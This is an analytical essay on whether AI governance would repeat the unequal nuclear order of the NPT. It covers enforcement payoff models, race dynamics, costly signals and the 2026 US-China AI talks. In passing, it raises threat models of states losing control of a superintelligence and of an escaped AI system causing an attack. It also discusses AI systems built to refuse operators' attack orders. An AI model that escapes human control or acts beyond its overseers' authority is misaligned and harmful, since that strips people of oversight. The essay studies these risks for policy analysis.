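The exemption came with a duty under Article VI, which requires every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race. In 1996, the International Court of Justice advised that states must complete these negotiations, not merely hold them. But Article VI sets no deadline and assigns no inspector to check compliance. A non-nuclear member that hides uranium risks referral to the Security Council and sanctions, while a nuclear member that builds more warheads mostly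 risks criticism.

The nuclear powers can point to large cuts. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 it had 12,241, about 90 percent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Washington and Moscow made most of these cuts as the Cold War ended and in the years after, so the thaw between them may explain the cuts better than Article VI does.

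The trend has since reversed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) notes that the two countries now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. He also argues that none of the five nuclear powers can credibly claim to comply with Article VI. China is building up its arsenal faster, and France has announced that it will expand its own.

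Members of the NPT met in New York in April and May 2026 to review the treaty, and for the third time in a row they failed to agree on a final document. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and also objected that the final draft left out an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian facilities under IAEA inspection. The conference president, Vietnam's Do Hung Viet, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the draft to the members.

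The dispute over Iran drew attention away from cuts to the rest of the text, which shrank from 13 pages to eight over five drafts. The five nuclear powers quarrelled in public about one another's arsenals but worked together to remove commitments to specific steps on disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that they rejected even a call to pursue discussions urgently. The final draft asked them only for "constructive dialogue". The campaign group Reaching Critical Will, quoted by InDepthNews, thought the document read as if the nuclear-armed states had written it.

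Other states did win two provisions in the draft. When the United States tried to delete support for the treaty banning nuclear tests, most members forced it to back down. The draft would also have set aside time at the next conference, in 2031, for members to question the nuclear powers about their national reports. Neither provision took effect, because the conference adopted nothing.

The claim of exemption is therefore correct for the nuclear order, but five rival powers are exempt, not one dominant power. Russia and China protected the privilege alongside the United States. When Viet proposed that members at least agree on ways to strengthen future reviews, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

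It is less clear that this unfairness weakens enforcement. IPS reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the conference's participants that nuclear states were wrong to assume others would keep their promises regardless of disarmament. Yet any member may leave the NPT on three months' notice, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Most governments seem to resent the bargain but still prefer it to leaving.

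### Who escapes punishment?

Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, though outside experts estimate that it has roughly 90 warheads. Historians believe that President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding in 1969 that the United States would stop pressing Israel to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Israel would neither test nor declare its weapons. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection. Israel did not comply, and the council imposed no penalty.

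Treaty law explains part of the contrast with Iran. Iran signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel never did, and the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. But the United States also imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan, which had never signed the treaty, when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister who soon became foreign minister, defended the Indian tests that year in the Foreign Affairs article *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the five recognised powers safer. He wanted either worldwide disarmament or equal security for everyone.

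Ten years later, India got an exception instead. Since 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group had told its members to sell reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group waived this condition for India. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and reaffirmed its voluntary halt to testing, but it kept its weapons and left the other eight uninspected. The Bush administration wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China. Pakistan asked for a similar deal but did not get one.

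The exception moved India closer to the privileged class but kept the division between the classes for everyone else. An enforcer can sometimes placate its most effective critic this way, but doing so shows other states that persistence and strategic value may count for more than compliance.

Friendship with the United States does not reliably protect a country from non-proliferation pressure. The British think tank BASIC lists two American partners, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, among the states under such pressure today, and in the 1970s the United States threatened South Korea and Taiwan. Whether the United States applies pressure seems to depend on what else it needs at the time, as it did when Pakistan became useful against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

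Selective punishment would also weaken an AI limit. In the enforcement game, a penalty of 5 kept states from racing if they expected to be punished 40 percent of the time. A favoured state that expected punishment only 10 percent of the time would race, because it would get 4.5 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint. Its disfavoured rival would still hold back, because it would get −1 from racing and 0 from restraint. This is the model's one-sided outcome, except that the favoured state, not the enforcer, is the one racing alone.

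### Can states consent to hegemony?

The political scientist Nick Ritchie uses "hegemony" more broadly. *A hegemonic nuclear order* (2019) draws on a tradition in which a hegemonic order rests on consent as well as force. Powerful states build institutions and spread ideas that make their position look natural. In the nuclear case, most people came to see a few states' arsenals as a normal part of keeping the peace and other states' nuclear ambitions as the danger.

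Ritchie interprets the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as a revolt against this order. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty, which bans nuclear weapons for all members equally. No nuclear-armed state has joined. According to Shaw, the first Trump administration told governments that had joined that they had "made a strategic error" and should withdraw.

Ritchie's account explains why the exemption has lasted without constant threats. It also means that a state's signature on a treaty doesn't prove the treaty is fair. But almost any behaviour fits the account, since critics can describe joining as consent to hegemony and refusing as resistance to it. A better test is whether a state would want the rule even without pressure to accept it. By that standard, the NPT is only partly hegemonic, because many members want their neighbours to stay bound.

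### Is an unequal order better than open proliferation?

The main defence of the nuclear order is that it has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the measures around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. A weak country that gives up the bomb may envy the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, but its realistic alternative might be a region full of nuclear-armed neighbours.

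The number of possible nuclear confrontations grows faster than the number of nuclear states. Nine states form 36 pairs, while 30 would form 435. Most pairs have no quarrel, and a few political scientists, notably Kenneth Waltz, argued that nuclear weapons make states more cautious and so prevent wars. But each new arsenal increases the risk of theft, accidents and false alarms, and nearby countries bear those risks whether or not they have nuclear weapons.

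The defence is weaker for a state that fears one of the exempt powers than for one that mainly fears its neighbours. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and joined the NPT in 1994 in return for security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. The argument also justifies restraint by weak states but not the privileges of the five exempt powers, because the world would have just as few nuclear states if those five kept smaller arsenals or accepted stricter reviews.

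### Why nuclear superiority was not permanent rule

American dominance over the other nuclear states never became permanent, or even complete, although the privilege of the five recognized nuclear states looks permanent on paper, especially since members extended the NPT indefinitely in 1995. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon uses North Korea to show why. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population less than half of South Korea's and 7 percent of America's. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a major power. Now its own arsenal makes it fairly secure against invasion, and the United States has not been able to make it stop building warheads, despite having thousands more.

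Nuclear weapons also did little to help their owners make better ones, but a lead in AI might help its holder build better AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" shared by a number of AI developers and strategists. Its supporters expect that whoever first hands AI research over to AI systems (the "intelligence recursion" that worries Hendrycks and colleagues) will pull steadily further ahead.

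How much a small lead in AI grows depends on when each side automates its research and how fast it improves afterward. In a hypothetical example, two states each double their AI capability every year, and one is three months ahead, which makes it about 19 percent more capable. The leader then automates its research and starts doubling every month. By the time its rival automates too, three months later, the leader is eight times as capable. If both then double monthly, the leader stays three months ahead and eight times as capable. The ratio would keep growing only if each doubling came sooner than the one before. Spying by the rival or a chip shortage in the leading state could narrow the lead.

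A lead in AI capability must also give its holder power over other countries. The doctrine's supporters expect advanced AI to produce new weapons, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, better missile defences and automated factories to build the hardware. A country with a large enough lead could force every other country to stop its AI programme. That would be a decisive strategic advantage, and enforcement would then make it last. Unlike a ban on rival bombs, which leaves a rival free to grow richer or invent other weapons, a ban on rival AI could take away the rival's means of catching up.

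Some supporters hope for this, at least for democracies. Amadori and colleagues quote a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which democracies turn their superiority in AI into a durable advantage and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei, like Aschenbrenner, wanted these democracies to offer others a share of the benefits. Sharing the benefits might make the order more attractive without making it less permanent.

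### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence. One is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that these assumptions make a race self-defeating, because a state would have to get past three dangers to win.

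The race to superintelligence could start a war. If superintelligence would make a rival's nuclear deterrent useless, the rival has a strong reason to stop the project before it finishes, perhaps through a limited attack that it hopes won't escalate. Katzke and Futerman see only three cases in which the rival wouldn't attack. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might hide its project, but the data centres, power supplies and staff would be hard to conceal. Or the rival might expect to win the race itself, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. Tight security also gives the rival more reason to attack, because it can't steal the research instead.

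A state that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is in general, only on what the argument for racing implies about it. A system that could defeat the armed forces of great powers could also defeat those of the state that built it. Its abilities would also have to grow very quickly to give that state such an advantage before anyone could respond, which would leave little time to develop or test ways of controlling it.

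If the system stayed under control, a handful of people would control it. They might be company executives, project leaders or security officials, and they would have the same advantage over their own country that it had over the rest of the world. A coup would become much easier. A fast and secret project could also free American leaders from having to answer to voters, courts and Congress, which is the usual reason for trusting an American enforcer. The hegemon might then be a small group of Americans who ruled other Americans as well as the rest of the world.

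Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to do so, and would race only out of fear. Their payoff table seems to contain a slip. It gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make restraint the better choice in every case. Their text implies that these two numbers should be swapped. Mutual restraint then gives each state 10, mutual racing gives each 1, and a state that races alone gets 2 while the other gets 0.

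Suppose one state thinks the other will hold back with probability t. Restraint is worth 10t on average, and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t, so restraint is better whenever t is above 1/9. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, t would have to be above 1/2. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that verification can be far from perfect and that a shared fear of war may be "enforcement enough".

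The result depends on both governments seeing the danger, as it does in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's similar argument. A government that expects to win safely still faces a prisoner's dilemma, and only a penalty will keep it from racing. Katzke and Futerman therefore show more convincingly that an informed state should not race than that no state will.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think preventive war is possible but uncertain. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over an activity that looks harmless. But if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, a government might take the kind of risk Washington took in the Cuban missile crisis.

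### Would countermeasures blunt the lead?

Fearon rejects the assumption that Katzke and Futerman grant. Besides countermeasures such as decoys and smuggled warheads, he points to limits on any intelligence, however great. If a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, no intelligence can predict the choice. A brilliant weapon design still needs factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people who disagree.

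He also sees no point in assuming that AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If it could, he argues, racing to build it would make little sense, because no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable.

Even if Fearon is right, his argument applies only to states with nuclear weapons. Of the United Nations' 193 members, 184 have none, though some have a nuclear-armed ally. A dominant power would not need to defeat China's deterrent to govern what Brazil or Kenya may do with AI. Partial hegemony may therefore be the more likely form, with a few nuclear-armed states out of reach and most others living under rules they did not make.

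### How states reacted to being ranked

The United States briefly tried to write such a hierarchy into its export controls. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published an AI "diffusion" rule that sorted countries into three tiers.

| Rank | Countries | Access to advanced American chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
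| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Portugal, Israel, Brazil and the Gulf states | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, with some exceptions and higher limits for approved companies |
| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes | Close to none |

Middle-tier countries could have doubled their national allowance by signing a security agreement with the US government. American companies with general approval to build abroad would have had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

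The rule was designed to keep a lead, not to enforce a limit. A cluster of 50,000 Nvidia H100s, working at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling for a training run in about 14 hours. No ceiling applied to training in the United States. The ranks also did not depend on any violation. Poland and Portugal, both members of NATO and the European Union, had not broken a rule on AI.

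Lower-ranked governments objected at once. The European Commission complained that Washington had split the EU's single market and said all member states should be able to buy American chips without limits. Poland's government protested too. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, also attacked the rule.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. One reason it gave was the harm to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had reduced to "second-tier status". The same week, President Trump and the leader of the United Arab Emirates, a middle-ranked country, unveiled plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

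The episode suggests that American dominance over AI would not be easy to lock in. Allies, customers and American companies all opposed the ranking of countries, and it lasted four months. But ending it did not give other countries a say in American policy. Washington went back to bargaining with them one at a time, which suits rich states with spare electricity better than poor ones and leaves more room for favouritism than a published ranking.

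### China's charge

China's government has raised the charge of hegemony for years. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it argued that major powers should not seek absolute military advantage through AI or use it to pursue hegemony. In February 2023, its foreign ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which accuses Washington of using monopoly power and technology restrictions to hold back other countries. Its examples include American pressure on Japan's chip industry in the 1980s, so the complaint also covers how Washington treats its allies.

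The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, states that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress, and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt the supply chain.

At the 2026 NPT conference, China's delegate Sun Xiaobo made a related argument about nuclear weapons. He dismissed an American proposal for talks among the nuclear powers as an attempt to shift responsibility away from the country with the largest arsenal. (Most estimates put Russia's arsenal as slightly larger than America's.) Beijing could use the same reasoning to argue that the leader in AI should stop first.

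China's own conduct fits poorly with its calls for equality. It is one of the five powers the NPT exempts from its ban on nuclear weapons, it is expanding its arsenal, and it helped strip disarmament commitments from the conference's text. Its rare-earth rules of October 2025 applied abroad, much as American chip rules do. A Chinese enforcer might therefore behave no better than an American one. China's charge against Washington can still be accurate, and the principle of equal rights is useful whoever states it. Equal rights would rule out Aschenbrenner's plan, in which one coalition builds what it forbids to others, but would allow a ceiling that applied to everyone.

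### Temporary dominance against an uncontrolled race

Defenders of the enforcer can concede much of this. Their best reply is that equality is not an available alternative to American dominance. If the alternative is a race in which several states cut corners to build something they cannot control, a period of unequal rule may be the lesser evil, provided that it ends. A single leader with a secure lead could take the time to test its systems properly, while anyone in a close race would risk falling behind by doing so.

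Whether a government should prefer temporary dominance by one power to an uncontrolled race depends partly on how bad it thinks permanent subjection would be. Suppose the race has a 20 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that every government scores at 100, for an expected harm of 20. Temporary dominance has a 5 percent chance of the same catastrophe and a 20 percent chance of becoming permanent. A government that scores permanent subjection at 30 faces an expected harm of 5 + 6 = 11 under dominance, so it should accept the enforcer. One that scores it at 90 faces 5 + 18 = 23, so it should prefer the race. Governments that agree on every probability can therefore disagree about the policy. The power proposing to be the enforcer has the least reason to worry about permanence, because it would not be subject to anyone and counts only the 5.

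The reply also depends on the enforcer using its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present American government would do this. It has declared a goal of "global AI dominance" but, in their view, has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want. They also see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. If it isn't, an American bid for temporary dominance could start the race it is supposed to prevent.

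America's monopoly on the bomb lasted four years and ended only when the Soviet Union built its own. Under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the privilege of the five recognized nuclear powers was also supposed to be temporary, but it has lasted since 1970 because nearly every other state agreed not to compete. A successful AI enforcer would have stopped its competitors, so its dominance could not end the way the American monopoly did. Other states would have only its promise to step down, unless they had secured a way to enforce that promise while they still had bargaining power.

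## Can the enforcer be bound, or enforcement be shared?

An enforcer could make its promise more reliable by restricting its own options, sharing its technology, letting rivals pressure it in return, or enforcing the limit jointly with them. Each approach has to overcome the enforcer's temptation to race while others hold back. In the earlier two-state example, an enforcer that nobody can punish gets 5 by racing while its target holds back and 3 if both hold back, so it will respect its own limit only if something outweighs the extra 2 it gets from racing.

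### Why would a leading state limit itself?

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) examines this problem in the orders that states built after major wars. A state that has just won such a war is much stronger than the others but expects its lead to shrink. It can exploit the lead while it lasts, or use it to set up institutions that will protect its interests later. Weaker states will join willingly only if they have some protection against domination. So the leading state accepts limits on how it uses its power and gives others a say, and in return it gets an order it does not have to impose by constant coercion.

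His best-known example is the United States after 1945, which tied itself to Western Europe and Japan through alliances and economic institutions. He thought democracies were better at making such commitments, partly because foreign governments can follow their debates and lobby their officials.

An example with invented numbers shows when this bargain makes sense. Suppose that without binding rules, a dominant power gets a payoff of 5 a year while it leads and 0 a year once another state replaces it. With rules that outlast its lead, it gets 3 every year. By accepting the rules, it gives up 2 in each year of dominance and gains 3 in each later year. If it looks 20 years ahead and counts every year equally, it should accept the rules if it expects to lead for fewer than 12 of those years.

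The more confident a government is that AI will give it a permanent, decisive strategic advantage, the less reason it has to bind itself, because it may see no future decline to insure against. Other governments then have more reason to want it bound. Ikenberry's argument works better on a government that thinks its rivals will catch up, or at least might.

The American settlement after 1945 was also incomplete. The United States kept enough votes at the International Monetary Fund to block major decisions alone. It bound itself mainly to its allies and made no comparable commitments to the Soviet Union. An AI order built the same way might reassure Japan and Germany but not China. An order that bound the leader to the same limit as everyone else would produce mutual restraint for as long as later governments chose to stay in it.

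### What would convince a rival?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the harder case of reassuring adversaries. A restrained United States, in their sense, could still build the most powerful AI in the world but would not "trample" other countries, meaning use that AI to threaten their survival. They argue that making this promise believable is in the United States' own interest, because a rival that expects to lose its independence may start a preventive war.

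They see two main reasons for rivals to doubt the promise. First, American behaviour today is weak evidence of how the United States would behave once nobody could resist it, and costs that look large now might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Second, American intentions could change, because new officials take over and existing ones may come to enjoy power.

A state can try to overcome such doubts with a costly signal, an action that would be too expensive if its promise were false. Patell and Guest compare four kinds:

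| Signal | When the United States pays | Example | Why a rival might still doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | A state that nobody can resist may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems follow published rules | An aggressive state would pay too, to avoid a war before it was ready |
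| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work | The same |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | The deposit may be too small, or the United States may seize it back |

Suppose the United States would gain 50 by trampling its rivals. If it has already spent 10 on a signal, it ends up with 40 if it tramples them and −10 if it does not. Trampling them still leaves it 50 better off, so the signal has not changed its incentive. With a penalty of 10 for breaking its promise, it would end up with 40 if it broke the promise and 0 if it kept it, so it would still break the promise. Only a penalty of at least 50 would remove the incentive to do so.

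Patell and Guest's formal model gives the same result for tying hands. In its basic version, a signal can't show whether a government is peaceful or aggressive, because an aggressive one gains even more by pretending to be peaceful. A large enough penalty still works, because it makes aggression unprofitable for both kinds.

They consider reducible costs among the more promising signals, because these do not depend on voters or foreign governments punishing a broken promise. The United States could, for example, keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. American policy is moving the other way. President Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but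 offers few results* (2026).

"Foreclosure guarantees" would go further by removing the ability to trample anyone. AI systems might refuse to help with an attack even when their operators asked. Weapons might work only in response to aggression, an idea that Patell and Guest trace to the engineer Eric Drexler, who called such weapons "active shields" in 1987. Rivals that could confirm such a guarantee would no longer have reason to fear being trampled. But developers do not yet know how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would also need to know that the United States had no secret systems without the restriction. The guarantee would also have to carry over to every later system that the restricted ones helped build.

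More ordinary steps could start sooner. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and Congress could insist on a say before a first strike. The wording of that requirement would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting, or expected to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover a quick attack by automated weapons. Such reforms could also backfire if rivals took them as a sign that new weapons were close.

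Patell and Guest doubt that any of this would fully reassure a government that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. They think real governments will be less sure, and so easier to reassure. Suppose a rival would lose 20 from a preventive war and 100 from being trampled. It attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 percent. If it sees a 30 percent chance that the United States will gain the advantage, and an 80 percent chance that it would then use it, the chance of being trampled is 24 percent and the rival attacks. Modest signals that lowered the 80 percent to 60 would reduce that chance to 18 percent, and the rival would wait. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the signals would have to lower the 80 percent to 20 or less.

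None of these measures stops the United States from racing, and they could even make one-sided restraint easier to enforce. In the earlier example, a target that feared permanent subjection valued one-sided restraint at −10, and the enforcer needed an expected penalty of 11 to deter it from racing. If reassurance made the target safer and raised that value to 0, an expected penalty of 1 would be enough to restrain it while the enforcer raced.

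Deposits could produce mutual restraint if governments tied them to the AI limit itself. An enforcer would prefer to stay within the limit if exceeding it meant losing a deposit worth more than 2. But it would have to hand over the deposit before it became strong enough to take the deposit back or rich enough not to mind losing it.

### Paying with technology

A leader can also compensate others for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race in which a leader gives a laggard some of its technology in exchange for restraint.

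In each round, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, which benefits a state more if its rival lacks it, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any new discovery could produce "transformative AI", which ends the race. From then on, every round benefits the winner and harms the loser.

Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same, but it keeps the final breakthrough. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends for good and both can race again. While the deal lasts, the laggard gets technology without paying for research, and the leader can be sure of finishing first. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is doing research.

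Whether both sides accept can depend on the size of the gap between them. In this simplified example with invented numbers, if the laggard won a race, it would gain 30 and the leader would lose 60. If the leader shared its technology, the laggard would gain 8 and the leader would lose 8.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Value of racing to the laggard | Expected loss to the leader from a race | Result |
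|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 12 | 24 | The laggard refuses and races |
| Medium | 20% | 6 | 12 | Both accept |
| Large | 5% | 1.5 | 3 | The leader refuses to share |

A laggard close behind would rather try to win than accept a deal, while a leader far ahead has little to fear from a race and keeps its technology. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In one of their calculations, the deal works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead.

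Surprisingly, higher stakes can help, because a leader that fears defeat more will share over a wider range of gaps to prevent a race. When Stafford and Trager make losing the race less harmful in the same calculation, the leader refuses to share, whatever the size of its lead.

The effect depends on how much ordinary AI discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any payment. If they are worth a great deal, both sides keep researching however large the gap is. A leader may share even with a distant laggard if the laggard's research poses a large enough accident risk to both.

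The leader could offer money instead, but sometimes the laggard has good reason to refuse it. Under a cash deal, the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard stands still, so the gap widens. The laggard expects the leader to stop paying once the gap is too wide to close, so it plans to resume racing just before then. The leader anticipates this and plans to stop paying even earlier, and so on until neither side accepts the deal. Sharing technology avoids this problem because the laggard stays close enough to race again if the leader cheats. Cash still works in some cases where sharing technology doesn't.

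Neither side has to see everything the other does. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. The deal can still hold if the breakthrough is far off or if accidents are likely or severe, because then cheating brings little benefit. In another extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares something on a fixed schedule instead.

Stafford and Trager see a similar bargain in the NPT. The superpowers began adding the promise of peaceful nuclear technology only in the second half of 1967, after many states without the bomb had objected to their draft. Several of the objectors could have built a bomb fairly soon, which gave them bargaining power. Stafford and Trager acknowledge Swango's contrary view that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that gave up the bomb, and also shared technology with some that stayed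 outside the treaty.

They also cite evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The problem could be worse for AI, because the technology a leader would share is harder to separate from the technology it wants to keep to itself.

In the model's deal, the laggard holds back in return for compensation while the leader goes on to build transformative AI. Once the leader has built it, the laggard can no longer punish it for anything. A dominant enforcer might not even offer compensation, because if it can stop the laggard by threatening punishment, it has no more need to share than a leader that is too far ahead. American chip controls may make a deal with China less likely if they widen the gap too much, and most small states are probably already too far behind to demand one.

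### Pressure that both sides can use

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler argues that states could use pressure to reach an outcome that benefits both sides. He describes two rivals that can each seek domination or cooperate to build a stable defence, in which both can protect themselves and neither can conquer the other.

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
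| A seeks domination | 100, −100 | Uncertain, possibly 100 or −100 for either |

Drexler values winning at 100, cooperating at 95 and losing at −100. Winning is worth only 5 more than cooperating because he expects advanced AI to make both sides so rich that conquest would add little. If a state that seeks domination wins with probability s and otherwise loses, its expected payoff is 100s − 100(1 − s), which is more than 95 only if s is above 97.5 percent. If cooperating were worth only 50, the threshold would be 75 percent. Drexler admits that his numbers may leave out some of what a government would gain by crushing an enemy or recovering lost territory.

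He gives three reasons why governments do not already cooperate. Most do not believe a stable defence is possible, their armed forces prepare to win rather than to make war pointless, and each fears the other would take advantage of any concession. A state that recognises the opportunity should therefore press its rival to recognise it too, using ordinary diplomatic leverage and the dangers of the race.

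Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish, which the target may doubt because carrying it out would also harm the punisher. A warning is a statement of what will happen anyway if the target goes ahead. A state that says it will defend its own territory is giving a warning, whereas a promise to use nuclear weapons on behalf of an ally is a threat. In an AI race, one government might warn another that both could be destroyed if both keep seeking superiority, and that it will keep arming for as long as its rival does.

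Such a warning avoids some of the problems with threats, because a government doesn't have to prove that it would arm against a rival trying to dominate it. But the target still needs assurance that the other side won't arm if it stops. Otherwise, stopping would leave it worse off. A government could also treat any refusal of its plan as proof of hostility. Drexler suggests that a rival that understands the plan and still rejects it may have hostile intentions, and that further military preparations would then be a natural response.

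He adds in a footnote that the rival should be welcome to apply similar pressure in return. In Aschenbrenner's plan, by contrast, only one side sets terms. If the target could impose an expected penalty of more than 2 on an enforcer that raced, the enforcer would prefer mutual restraint. China might be able to do this through its control of minerals, but most countries have no such leverage over a dominant power.

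Even between equals, Drexler's proposal would limit weapons and ambitions rather than AI. He wants to redirect the race towards defence and verification, using systems designed by very advanced AI. That would do little for anyone who, like Scher and colleagues, mainly fears losing control of that AI. His proposal also requires inspectors to tell defensive systems from offensive ones, which may be no easier than telling military AI from civilian AI, the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe.

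### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Rivals can put pressure on each other more effectively if they also enforce the limit on AI together, as the United States and the Soviet Union partly did to curb the spread of nuclear weapons. So far, the United States and China have agreed only to talk about AI.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. About a week before Trump and Xi's next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

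These measures could help prevent mistakes. A government that quickly learned that an escaped AI system had caused an attack might not retaliate against the country the system came from. Shared tests might one day help inspectors decide which systems break a limit. But neither measure sets limits, provides for inspections or penalises violations.

The public results in November came from the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen on the 19th. It is unclear whether the dialogue also held a separate session. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump announced the next day that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reports that he did not say what they would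 be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Outsiders would struggle to check even a clear rule, because a strike that an officer approved can look the same as one that a machine ordered.

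Bessent said the understanding would not affect competition for AI supremacy and that American companies had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, over Beijing's objections. Trump, who had just promised joint guardrails, said that whoever wins in superintelligence wins. The Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan concludes in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly with Beijing while keeping its technological advantage.

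So the talks have not yet moved either country from racing to restraint, whether unilateral or mutual. They may still make a later agreement easier to reach. Patell and Guest point out that regular diplomacy gives governments somewhere to negotiate more demanding commitments, and lets each judge whether the other believes its assurances. An enforceable agreement would need at least a written limit, a way to check compliance and a penalty that each country could impose on the other. Trump's stated opposition to any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence may not rule out a bilateral deal, but it makes a wider one less likely.

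### Would joint enforcement be a duopoly?

Critics object that an arrangement between two powers would be a duopoly, in which Washington and Beijing decide what everyone else may do. Trump's description gives them some support. He said that he and Xi, "the two of us", would set the guardrails, and he portrayed the United States and China as the only leading players.

Middle powers are states that have real economic or diplomatic influence but do not lead in frontier AI. A failure in either country would affect them, but they are not included in the dialogue between the two.

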